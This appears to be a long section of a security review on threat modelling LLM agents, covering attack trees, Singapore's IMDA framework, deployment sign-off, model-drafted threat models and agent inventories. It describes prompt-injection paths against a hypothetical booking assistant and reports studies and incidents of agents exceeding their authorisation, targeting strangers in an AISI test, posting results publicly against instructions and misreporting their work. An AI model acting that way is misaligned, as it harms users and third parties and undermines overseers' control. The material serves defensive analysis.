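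Van hamme and colleagues accept that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. As a partial remedy, they suggest considering the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible paths, alongside the score for the easiest one. This would show that the container helps even though the score stays at 9. But the published scores describe only the easiest path, so a team has to decide for itself how much weight to give the number of remaining paths.

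A missing route can matter more than a wrong rating, as the browser example shows. The researchers say that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues used. They point out that the structure makes a gap easy to repair, because the team can add a new technique and see at once which harms it affects, but somebody has to notice the gap first. They haven't tried the method on systems with several agents, and they advise using a separate method for privacy.

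### Attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses similar trees for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can look up health records. It has one attack-defence tree for each of three harms: interference with medical procedures, leaks of health records, and loss of access to them. These trees also show controls next to the steps they make harder.

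Each attack has preconditions, such as a stolen login, followed by an execution step, such as a prompt injection. The researchers score how easy each step is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws. The formula is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are how close the attacker has to get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a legitimate user has to do something. The researchers rate a step on these factors by finding a similar flaw in a public catalogue and reusing its ratings. This gives them a starting point outside their own judgement, although they still have to decide which flaw is similar.

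As in MATRA, they take the highest value among alternatives and the lowest among steps that must all succeed. They add the impact once, at the top of the tree. The easiest attacks score 3.89 for ease and 3.60 for impact, a total of 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

The table shows what different defences do to the prompt injection attack on medical procedures. Costs run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

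| Defences | Ease of getting access | Ease of injection | Total score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways of getting access | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 | 2 to 3 |
| Clean up inputs and separate them from instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1 to 3 |
| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2 to 4 |

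Protecting one way of getting access helps only a little, because the attacker can use another. Cleaning up inputs reduces the score further and may cost less. Human approval makes no difference to the score once all five ways of getting access are hardened, although Nagaraja and Bahsi consider it a useful last resort for actions with serious consequences. Logging and alerts don't change the score either, because they don't make any attack harder, but they are still worth keeping because they can limit the damage.

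The scores rely on some questionable assumptions. The researchers treat an injection as more complex if most routes to access are complex, although an attacker needs only the easiest one. When the routes are evenly split, they assume high complexity and call this conservative, even though making the attack look harder lowers its score. The tree also requires the attacker to get into the prompt channel first, for example by hijacking a user's account. But anyone can email the booking assistant, so stronger logins would not block that route.

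The finer scale doesn't produce a finer ranking, because 13 of the 15 main attack branches across the three trees score exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores match because most of the attacks they chose are easy to carry out over a network and they gave all three harms the same impact score. They say equal scores don't mean that the risks are equivalent or need the same remedy, and that the change in a score after adding a defence is more informative than the score itself.

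This seems right for MATRA too, since most of the booking assistant's harms have the same impact rating. Neither study compares its scores with attacks on a running system, so the scores are more useful for choosing between two designs than for proving that either is safe.

### What Singapore's framework adds

After scoring the risks, a team still has to decide whether to deploy. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives official advice on that decision in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers organisations that build their own agents and those that use someone else's. The government launched the framework on 22 January, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore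 Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA asks organisations to do four things:

1. Assess the risks before deployment and limit what the agent can do.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable for it.
3. Use technical controls, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards.
4. Give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

IMDA lists factors that affect impact and likelihood but gives no formula for combining them. Impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can make changes, and whether those changes can be undone. Likelihood depends on the agent's freedom to choose steps, its exposure to outside systems, the complexity of the task and the system, and how much the organisation can see of a supplier's agent. A team can use these factors to check its MATRA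 ratings. For example, if it has rated the impact of a mistaken email as Low, it should reconsider, because a sent email can't be reliably recalled.

IMDA also asks organisations to consider the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls. Some will always remain, and the organisation has to decide whether it can tolerate it. Neither IMDA nor Van hamme and colleagues set a maximum acceptable level.

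### Four possible decisions

A team should agree on the highest score it will accept before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may choose a limit that the agent happens to meet. The team then has four options. Neither source gives a rule for choosing between them, so the conditions below are a suggestion.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example on the booking platform |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Every score is already within the limit | An agent that only reports how many people signed up |
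| Deploy with named controls | Controls bring every score within the limit, and the team has tested them | An agent that proposes changes to bookings and makes them only when the developer confirms |
| Narrow the tools | The scores stay too high unless the agent loses some of its access | An agent that answers support email without a shell and can look up only the sender's bookings |
| Refuse | The task needs dangerous access and nobody can justify the remaining risk | The assistant as the specification describes it |

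IMDA's advice on OpenClaw supports refusing to deploy the booking assistant in its current form. IMDA advises organisations not to deploy unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, not to give a single agent unrestricted access, and not to install OpenClaw on a main work computer that contains sensitive data. The booking assistant goes against all of this advice.

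The published scores don't justify deployment either, because they cover only three of the nine harms. The developer would still need to score the other six, including stolen credentials and weakened security settings.

An agent can keep much of its value when its tools are restricted. IMDA describes how a private bank owned by OCBC uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. The agents extract information, write drafts and check them, but people review the work at important points and make the final decision. An injected instruction in a customer's document could still distort a draft, but the agents couldn't approve the customer.

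A team can make a different deployment decision for each type of task an agent does. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, rated each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security or live systems.

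That approach would suit the booking platform. An agent could count sign-ups by itself, ask before changing a booking and have no access to the live website. But an action that can be reversed may still do lasting harm. Dayos reviews a sample of its automated actions every two weeks, and an engineer could reverse a wrong password reset then, but not what an impostor had done with the account in the meantime. The case study is also Dayos's own report, and its results are about cost and speed.

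A team that chooses to deploy with named controls should write down each control and how it tested it, in more specific terms than "human oversight". IMDA recommends enforcing approvals in software rather than in the agent's instructions, and testing restrictions by trying actions that they should block. It also recommends refusing an action by default if the person who must approve it can't be reached. For the booking assistant, the developer could test the allow-list by sending the agent a harmless injection that asks it to email an address outside the list, and checking that the email doesn't go out.

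### Who signs

The people who build an agent shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether it is safe enough. IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses and limits on data access, product teams build and test the agent, and cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and model threats. IMDA doesn't say who must accept the residual risk.

PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, has a more specific arrangement for the three agents it uses to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for making sure people oversee the system. A separate technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls, and another team builds and monitors the agents. The people who use a draft must check and approve it first.

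A simple approval process would need two signatures. A security reviewer confirms that the attack paths are plausible and the controls work. The owner then accepts the remaining risk, if they have the authority. For example, if a leak could cost the company more than the owner is allowed to spend, somebody more senior should sign. The reviewer shouldn't accept the risk on the owner's behalf, because the owner would then have little reason to reduce it.

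The sign-off can fit under the one-page specification. If the developer chose the narrower support agent, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Narrow the tools, then deploy. |
| Version reviewed | Reads and answers support email; looks up the sender's bookings only; no shell, browser or memory. |
| Required controls | Software checks each lookup against the sender's account and sends replies only to the address on that account. |
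| Tests | The reviewer requested another customer's bookings and a reply to a different address. The software blocked both. |
| Remaining risk | A customer could receive a wrong or misleading answer. |
| Accepted by | The developer, after an outside reviewer confirmed the tests. |
| Review again | Before adding a tool, a data source or a new way to contact the agent. |

A signature can also set limits that the system enforces. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its payroll. The human resources director approves each monthly run separately by issuing a digital authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the maximum total payment. According to IMDA's case study, secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

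A solo developer has no security team or manager, so the same person would build the assistant, review it and accept the risk. Paying another developer for a few hours of review would help, but customers would still suffer much of the harm from a leak and have no say in the decision. The developer can accept a financial loss to the business, but has much less right to accept the exposure of other people's records for convenience.

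## Having a language model draft the threat model

A solo developer with nobody to review the booking assistant could paste the specification into a language model and ask what might go wrong. The model would quickly return a list of threats based on the page and on what it learned in training about similar systems. The list can therefore include attacks the developer has never heard of, but it can also describe parts of the assistant that don't exist.

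### What each kind of input lets a model find

A language model can use a one-page specification to find threats that follow from who is allowed to do what. For example, if an agent reads an inbox that anyone can write to and has a shell that runs any command, the model can recognize that an outsider might send a message that gets the agent to run harmful commands. A diagram adds the data flows and trust boundaries. A repository, which holds a program's source code and settings, adds details that nobody thought to put in the specification.

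In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra detail helps a drafting tool they had built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran the tool on VulnBank, a practice banking application with 63 known flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one drafted threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

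| Method and input | Flaws covered, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 tool, diagram only | 46 (73%) |
| GPT-5 tool, with some project documentation | 54 (86%) |
| GPT-5 tool, with more documentation | 52 (83%) |
| GPT-5 tool, the last two drafts merged | 58 (92%) |
| Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, same diagrams | 35 (56%) |

The language model's draft covered nearly three quarters of the flaws when it was given only the diagram. Adding documentation helped, though the draft with the most documentation covered slightly fewer flaws than the one before it. Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which uses STRIDE and a fixed library of threats, missed all ten AI flaws.

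The measure doesn't penalise a tool for listing threats that match no flaw, so a long list has an advantage. GPT-5 may also have seen VulnBank in training, although the researchers changed VulnBank's name in the input to reduce that risk.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that drafts threat models of agents, mainly from diagrams. The platform adds a category to STRIDE for attacks such as prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. Three vision models each list the threats they find in a diagram, then a separate reasoning model compares the lists and writes the final threat model.

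The researchers first fine-tuned the vision models by training them further on labelled examples. Before this, one model found only prompt injection in a sample agent. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use, and suggested countermeasures. But the researchers report only examples like this and training curves, not how many threats the models missed or got wrong. Software generated the roughly 1,200 training diagrams, and the curves show signs of overfitting, where a model partly learns its training examples instead of the general task. The model may have learned little more than to match labels to threats, such as "memory" to "context poisoning".

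*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts a threat model from a code repository. One model scans the code and summarises the application's services, login methods and data flows, and a second model writes threats from that summary. Further stages build attack trees, match each step to a catalogue of attack techniques and propose countermeasures. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications. For each application, it produced 12 threats and about 240 attack steps. An average run took nine minutes and cost about $8.

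One threat to a chatbot was an insider with permission to read the database table that stored full conversations, including personal details that the chatbot's filter had failed to remove. A one-page specification would probably have described this data only as "conversation history".

### When the model invents the architecture

The most serious problem with a one-page input is that the model may fill the gaps with guesses. For example, the booking assistant's specification doesn't include how the assistant checks who sent a Telegram message. A model might assume that the assistant accepts messages only from approved accounts, as a well-built system would, and leave out the threat of a stranger sending it instructions. It might also invent a web login page and list attacks on it.

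The developer would probably notice if the language model invented a login page. An outside reviewer with only the specification could not tell which features were real, because the model's guesses would read exactly like facts. The reviewer would waste time on an invented weakness, but could miss a real attack path if the model invented a protection against it.

*From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) deals with incomplete documents of this kind, but for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, rather than LLM agents. The paper's tool, ASTRAL, writes a fuller description from an incomplete diagram, then derives threats, attack paths and risk scores. One test case was a Ukrainian heating network where malware had cut off the heating in more than 600 apartment buildings for two days. Its diagram didn't show how operators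 logged in, which protocols the equipment used or how the network was divided.

ASTRAL's prompt forbids the model to guess beyond what is visible in the diagram, but Huang and colleagues report that the tool "reconstructed" login flows across five trust boundaries and added protocol details for seven new attack paths. This is partly by design, because ASTRAL fills gaps by comparing the diagram with standard industrial layouts. The additions may be good guesses about a typical heating network, but the researchers didn't check them against the real one. The later stages still used this partly guessed architecture to calculate a risk score of 21.12%, which is far more precise than such inputs can support.

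Their measures could not have shown whether the model invented parts of the system. One counts impossible attack paths, and ASTRAL produced none as long as its rules were switched on, but an invented login system can still be possible. Another counts plausible trust boundaries. For a medical system with a very general diagram, the average count was 4.8 under the normal settings, 7.9 when the researchers made the model's word choice more random, and 8.6 when they restricted its choice of words. They treat the higher counts as an improvement, but without the real architecture to check against, the extra boundaries could equally be inventions.

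Source code leaves fewer gaps, but it doesn't solve the problem. The most common defect in ThreatForest's threats was mentioning components that weren't in the scanner's summary, even though ordinary software checked that each threat referred to components on the list. Presumably a threat can pass the check by naming a real component in one place and still mention an invented one in its description.

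### Prompt sensitivity and generic threats

Small changes in a request can also change the answer. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested whether further training on telecoms or security text makes models better at STRIDE. The threats were to 5G mobile networks, not agents, and instead of drafting a threat model, each model only had to choose which of the six STRIDE categories applied to a threat described to it.

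The researchers tested eight fairly small models in 52 configurations on six threats, and checked every answer by hand. They scored each configuration with this formula:

penalised F1 = F1 × (1 − share of invalid answers)

F1 combines the share of the model's chosen categories that were correct with the share of the correct categories that it chose. An answer was invalid if, for example, it was empty or contradicted itself.

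The best score was 68.75%, from a general-purpose model that found 11 of the 14 correct categories and added seven wrong ones. The specialised models did not consistently beat the general ones. When the researchers put the same request into the best model's standard chat format, its score fell to 55.56%.

None of the models expressed uncertainty or declined to answer, but the prompt asked only for the applicable categories, which did little to encourage either response. Larger current models would probably score higher, and the test covered only six threats. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a model would produce the same draft again. In the VulnBank test, two merged drafts covered more flaws than either one alone.

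Many drafts also contain generic threats. "An attacker could use prompt injection to access sensitive data" applies to almost every agent and doesn't identify what the developer should fix. Feedback from 14 security practitioners who tried ASTRAL suggested that its conclusions became general when the diagram didn't represent the system well. The practitioners, all from the first author's professional network, rated its usefulness at 4.64 out of 5 but its trustworthiness at 4.00, the lowest of their four ratings.

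A reviewer can spot a generic threat by asking whether it would be just as true of a different agent. If so, the threat needs to name an input, an action and an asset from the specification. For the booking assistant, a better version would be "A customer's attachment makes the assistant look up other customers' bookings and email them to the attacker."

### Who grades the drafts

ThreatForest's scores come mainly from other language models. Three model raters with different instructions graded each item, and a fourth could only confirm or lower the grades. On their scale, 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. The score for technique matching is instead the share of matches that were acceptable. Leo and colleagues also asked ThreatForest's underlying model for everything in a single request and had the same raters grade the result.

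| Measure | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching steps to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | About 240 | 87 |
| Average cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest is more thorough, but the individual threats it identifies are no better. Its low score for matching techniques comes from a separate text-similarity program, which did much worse than the language model did by itself. For a small team with a one-page specification, a single careful request to a language model is probably enough to start with.

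The grades are less certain because, as Leo and colleagues acknowledge, model graders can share blind spots with the model that wrote the draft. To check the panel, they had a model from a different family grade a sample. It came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of judgments, but it gave the same grade only about half the time and was usually more lenient. So the panel was not especially lenient, but both families could still overlook the same threat.

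The raters also judged the threats against the scanner's summary, which was the source of those threats. If the scanner overlooked a service, the raters might have no information about it. Human experts could review the grades afterwards, but the published scores came from the panel.

Human graders can overlook a missing threat if they grade mainly for form. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the researchers scored threat-model reports by hand. GPT-5 mini met every criterion, while open-source models usually fell short. But a report could earn full marks for its threats by listing five distinct ones, correctly classified and fully documented, even if it omitted the most dangerous one.

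A few studies compare models' drafts with experts' work. In *AegisShield*, Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had identified in 15 case studies, and found the two sets similar in meaning. Some resemblance is not surprising, since there were over 500 generated threats per case study and only about 16 from experts. The similarity also doesn't show whether a single draft would include the experts' most important threats.

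*ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), a system for banks, achieved precision and recall above 0.70, but those figures measure whether it chose the right codes from a US government catalogue of security controls. According to *Auspex* (2025), Microsoft's tool generated the threats in the reference answers, and a language model proposed the countermeasures and codes, which experts then checked.

Adamov and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Van Landuyt and colleagues, who compared drafting tools with both experts and novices and found that no single way of prompting works best in every case.

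No published study appears to compare a language model's draft from a one-page description of an LLM agent with experts' threat models of the same agent. The closest evidence is the diagram-only result for VulnBank, which is a different kind of system. The share of the booking assistant's attack paths that a draft would miss is therefore unknown.

### A procedure for drafting

ASTRAL shows that telling a model not to guess isn't enough. It is safer to have the model list its guesses separately so a person can check them. The procedure below is a suggestion that nobody appears to have tested as a whole.

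1. Give the model the specification and a list of known agent threats, such as OWASP's. Tell it that "unknown" is an acceptable answer.
2. For each threat, require the input, the action and the asset, with the field and exact words on the page that support them.
3. Require a separate list of assumptions. This should include any protection the model has assumed, because that may be why a threat is missing.
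4. Ask for questions to the owner, and for each one, which threats the answer would add or remove.
5. Repeat the request in a new session with different wording, and combine the results.
6. Have a person check every citation against the page and every assumption with the owner.
7. Add the owner's answers to the specification and draft again.

Existing tools use some of these steps. ASTRAL prompts the model to list missing information, such as how logins work. ThreatForest can pause so that a person can correct the scanner's summary, and then a model asks the user follow-up questions. *Auspex* turns its input into a written description before deriving any threats, so a reviewer could check that description early.

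ThreatForest's software also rejects a summary if any required field is empty. A team that copies this check should let the model enter "unknown", because otherwise the model will probably guess.

Part of a good draft for the booking assistant might look like the following illustration, which is not model output.

| Threat | Words on the page | Assumption | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
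| A stranger orders the assistant to run a command | Permitted interactions: "Strangers may also be able to reach this channel" | The assistant doesn't check who sent a Telegram message | Does it ignore every account except yours? |
| A customer's attachment makes the assistant send out other people's bookings | Data sources: "email and attachments from anyone"; Tools: "email to any recipient" | The assistant opens attachments without asking | What happens when an email has an attachment? |
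| An injected instruction uses a stored key to issue refunds | Data sources: "keys to outside services" | One of the keys belongs to a payment service | Which services do the keys open, and what does each key allow? |

The third threat shows why assumptions need their own column. Without one, the payment key would look like a fact, although the specification mentions only keys to unnamed services.

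Software can confirm that the quoted words are on the page, but a person has to judge whether they support the threat. A model could quote "runs any command" correctly and then describe an attack that depends on something else. A second model may help find missing citations, but it shouldn't replace the person, since it may accept the first model's guesses.

The reviewer should make their own list before reading the draft, because it is hard to notice what a polished document leaves out. For the booking assistant, they could use the 61 pairs. If the draft misses any of these pairs, it may have missed other things too.

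The owner can answer many of the questions from memory, and tools that audit an agent's code can settle some of the others. If the owner doesn't know, the assumption should stay on the list as an open question, and the reviewer should rate the risk as if the protection were absent.

The specification should stay private, so before sending it to a language model, the team should choose a provider they trust with it. Leo and colleagues assume that the user trusts the company providing the model.

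## What the one page leaves out

A language model that drafts a threat model has to guess at whatever the specification omits, and so does a human reviewer. The omissions are of three kinds:

- facts that none of the five fields covers, such as whose login the agent uses;
- answers that are true but understate the agent's access, such as "shell";
- behaviour that nobody can predict from a form, such as whether the agent will keep to its task.

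### Facts that have no field

Credentials are the passwords, keys and other secrets that let an agent into a system. Two agents could have the same tools entry, "looks up bookings in the database", even though one uses a login that can only read bookings and the other uses the administrator's login. An injected instruction could make the second agent delete every booking. If an agent uses an employee's login, the database may also record the agent's mistakes as the employee's.

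The specification shows that an agent has a memory, but not how long the agent keeps its notes or who can correct them. An agent that cleared its memory every night would be at much less risk from false notes than one that kept everything.

The specification has no field for autonomy or for approval gates, the points where an action needs approval from a person or an independent check before it runs. The booking assistant's five entries would be the same whether the developer confirmed every command or none.

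The page also leaves out versions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would require the model's name and version, and a hash of the agent's standing instructions. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The harness matters as well as the model. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its instructions in about 14% of runs in two of the three harnesses tested and 18.9% in the other.

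The page also doesn't cover logs. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of executives, 76.1% rated clear audit trails as critical or highly critical. Their interviewees also wanted a record of which permissions were active when an agent made a decision, since the permissions may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

The page also leaves out where the agent is on the network. An agent on an office computer may be able to connect to internal systems that have weak protection because outsiders can't normally reach them.

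The permitted interactions field covers other agents only if they exchange messages with this one. Agents can also affect each other through a shared memory or database. *AgentFlow* (2026) recommends that an inventory record which agents can use which tools, what those tools can reach, how information passes through memory, and which safeguards protect the most consequential actions.

### Answers that understate the agent's access

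The specification records an agent's declared authority, which is what its team believes it can do. Even when every entry is true, this can differ from the agent's effective authority, which is what its credentials, tools and environment allow it to do.

"Shell" is the clearest example. The booking assistant's shell can presumably open any file that the developer's account can open. Van hamme and colleagues mention that OpenClaw keeps the key for the Claude model in its own folder, outside the workspace. The specification doesn't list that key, but an injected instruction could get the assistant to read it through the shell. The assistant also deploys fixes to the staging server, so the workstation presumably has some way to log in there, which the shell could also use.

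Add-on tools may have more access than their descriptions suggest. According to *MalTool* (2026), a malicious tool inherits the agent's privileges, including access to its files, memory and credentials. A tool that the team describes as "converts currencies" might therefore be able to read the database login.

Even an accurate description can leave out what happens on someone else's server. Chu describes an incident involving Postmark, an email service, in which a compromised connector copied outgoing messages to an attacker by adding a hidden recipient. A team using the connector could have written "sends email to customers" in good faith. Chu also cites a study by Hou and colleagues of hundreds of open-source connectors, a third of which put no limit on outbound network connections. The study had not been peer-reviewed, so Chu treats its figures as preliminary.

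The remedy is to describe the most a tool can do instead of what it usually does. For the booking assistant, a better entry would be "Shell: can run any command, open any file and use any saved login available to the developer's account."

### Whether the agent keeps to its task

If no control enforces the entries for purpose and permitted interactions, only the model's behaviour keeps the agent within them, and that behaviour is hard to predict.

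Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The researchers deliberately left such actions technically possible, and made sure the agent could finish each task without them.

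Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. It was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

Agents also overstepped without an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a user's instructions or existing files, and in 17.6% of runs that contained a malicious injection. The injections were fixed texts, and attackers who adapt to failures do much better, so this doesn't show that attacks matter less. But a reviewer who looks only for attackers will miss a lot of overstepping.

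Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, because the simulated user refused anything out of bounds. But the agents chose when to ask, so the difference may have other causes.

The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday work. It could be too low even for those situations, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance. The tasks were also short, with a five-minute limit.

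Other tests support this. *ScopeBench* (2026) covers agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems and have permission to attack only certain machines. It reports verified violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of trials. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent trying to do a good job can overstep by reading more data than it needs, using a tool for a new purpose, affecting people or systems outside the task, or scheduling further work after a one-off job. Each step can seem reasonable, and the specification's list of tools remains accurate.

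In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not anticipated that they would use it to target strangers. A specification that listed "internet access, for downloading tools" would have described the plan accurately without revealing this risk.

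The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and some of the tasks contained errors that made them seem impossible to solve as intended. AISI found no real-world harm from the behaviour and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It published them on a public website instead, because a benchmark's instructions were to post results there. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured failures like this.

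Reviewers should therefore judge the possible harm by the agent's tools and credentials, however narrow its stated purpose. Enforcing the limits in software helps, but may not prevent every harm. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that compete on shared systems. In that study, a runtime check blocked unauthorised actions and prevented most of the harm when the agent could complete its task legitimately, but an agent could still disadvantage another by misreporting the state of its own work.

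A team can add test results to the page, but the tests need to be run on the complete agent. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside a different harness.

### AgentRiskBOM

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. Companies use it to check, for example, whether they depend on a code library with a known flaw. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) argues that an inventory for an agent should also record what the agent is allowed to do. The paper's form has ten groups of fields.

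| Field group | What it records | Nearest field on the one page |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business | Owner, purpose |
| Model | Provider, model, version, hosting | None |
| Prompts and policy | Prompt hashes, control of changes, trusted inputs, defences against injection | Permitted interactions |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | Tools |
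| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, retention, retrieval logs | Data sources |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, code and network access, sandbox | Tools, in part |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, most powerful tool, approval gates, emergency stop | Owner, in part |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, areas of trust, passing on of identity | Permitted interactions |
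| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieval, approvals and memory changes | None |
| Provenance | Who or what produced the form, when, from which code, with what signature | None |

The completed form is a structured file that software can check and compare with earlier versions. A team can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, or refer to another inventory. The team doesn't have to disclose its full prompts or passwords.

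Dutta and Moharir filled in the form for 13 open-source agents, including coding agents, agents that search documents and multi-agent systems. For each type of agent, the field groups were on average over 75% complete. Seven agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. The researchers' formula gave the agents an average risk score of 53.5 out of 100, with AutoGPT highest at 71.0.

Logging was a common weakness. The researchers also scored each agent on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents had the highest average, at only 34.6 out of 100, and document-search agents averaged 21.0.

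In one of three tests of AgentRiskBOM, the researchers wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. They listed the fields a reviewer would need to notice each category, then checked which inventories contained those fields. AgentRiskBOM made all the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software inventory and 20.9% for an inventory designed for AI models.

The next test concerned authority drift, a change after review in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do. The researchers made 33 changes to the completed forms, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or turning off logging. Their software found all 33 and correctly identified the type of each.

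Finally, they scored the agents with a second formula and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. But the labels from the two formulas, such as "Moderate" or "High", matched for only six of the 13 agents.

### Why the best results are partly built in

Dutta and Moharir chose both the fields and the tests. They say the risks motivated the field groups, and they count a risk as visible if the form contains the fields they consider necessary for it, so a score of 100% is close to guaranteed. The older inventories score badly because their designers wanted to track software components and models, not approval gates.

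The researchers also compare the inventories on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM scores 14, and none of the others scores more than 2. This comparison has a similar problem, because 13 of the 16 capabilities are things the older inventories don't record at all, such as autonomy levels and credential scope.

The visibility test involved no reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people notice more risks with the longer form. Reviewers may not understand what a field's contents imply, even when the form includes it.

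The perfect result for detecting changes is also unsurprising, because the researchers edited fields in a structured file and their software compared the old and new versions. It would be harder to notice that somebody had given the agent a new key without updating the file. The researchers limit their claim to changes their form can represent, and warn that incomplete declarations can hide risk.

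The two scoring formulas agree fairly well on which agents need attention first, but both use the same declared facts, and neither has been checked against a record of real incidents. Dutta and Moharir recommend the scores only for setting priorities and spotting changes, and say people need to calibrate the labels.

The form is still useful as a checklist, especially its list of the fields needed for each risk.

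### Grading the five fields against 14 risks

Dutta and Moharir didn't assess a five-field page. The grades below apply their list to one, and another reviewer could reasonably disagree with some of them. The rule is:

- Met: the five fields cover every item that Dutta and Moharir list for the risk.
- Partly met: the five fields cover at least one item.
- Absent: the five fields cover none.

An item counts only if a field's instructions call for it. Facts that a careful author happens to add, or that a reviewer would have to infer, don't count.

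| Risk | Items the five fields cover | Items they don't cover | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Which inputs to trust | Defences, retrieval logs | Partly met |
| Tool poisoning | What the tool may do | Source, hash, review date | Partly met |
| Excessive agency | Who can stop the agent | Autonomy level, tool's risk tier, approvals | Partly met |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | Sensitivity of the data, outside communication | Output controls, logs | Partly met |
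| Poisoned documents | Sources, who can write to them, where trust ends | Retrieval logs | Partly met |
| Memory leakage | Type of memory | Retention, access control, logs of changes | Partly met |
| Credential misuse | None | Scope, storage, renewal, least privilege | Absent |
| Unsafe external action | Side effects, outside destinations | Approvals, logs | Partly met |
| Trust between agents | Which agents may give instructions | Shared memory, passing on of identity | Partly met |
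| Missing audit logs | None | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieval, approvals and memory changes | Absent |
| Missing approval | None | Approval rules, tool's risk tier, autonomy level, approval logs | Absent |
| Excessive cloud access | None | Credential scope, cloud permissions, least privilege, renewal | Absent |
| Destructive use of tools | Destructive side effects | Risk tier, sandbox, approvals, evidence of recovery | Partly met |
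| Supply chain compromise | None | Links to other inventories, origins, hashes, signatures, registry, reviews | Absent |

By this count, the booking assistant's specification fully meets none of the 14 categories, partly meets nine and has nothing for five. Some of the "absent" grades are strict. For instance, the specification mentions a file that contains the database login, so a more lenient reviewer might grade credential misuse as partly met.

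The result looks worse than it is. Seven of the lists, half of the total, include some kind of log, so a form without a field for logs can't meet any of them. The five fields were also enough to derive 61 feasible pairs for the booking assistant. They describe fairly well what the agent could do and who could influence it, but most of the missing items concern what would stop, limit or record a harmful action.

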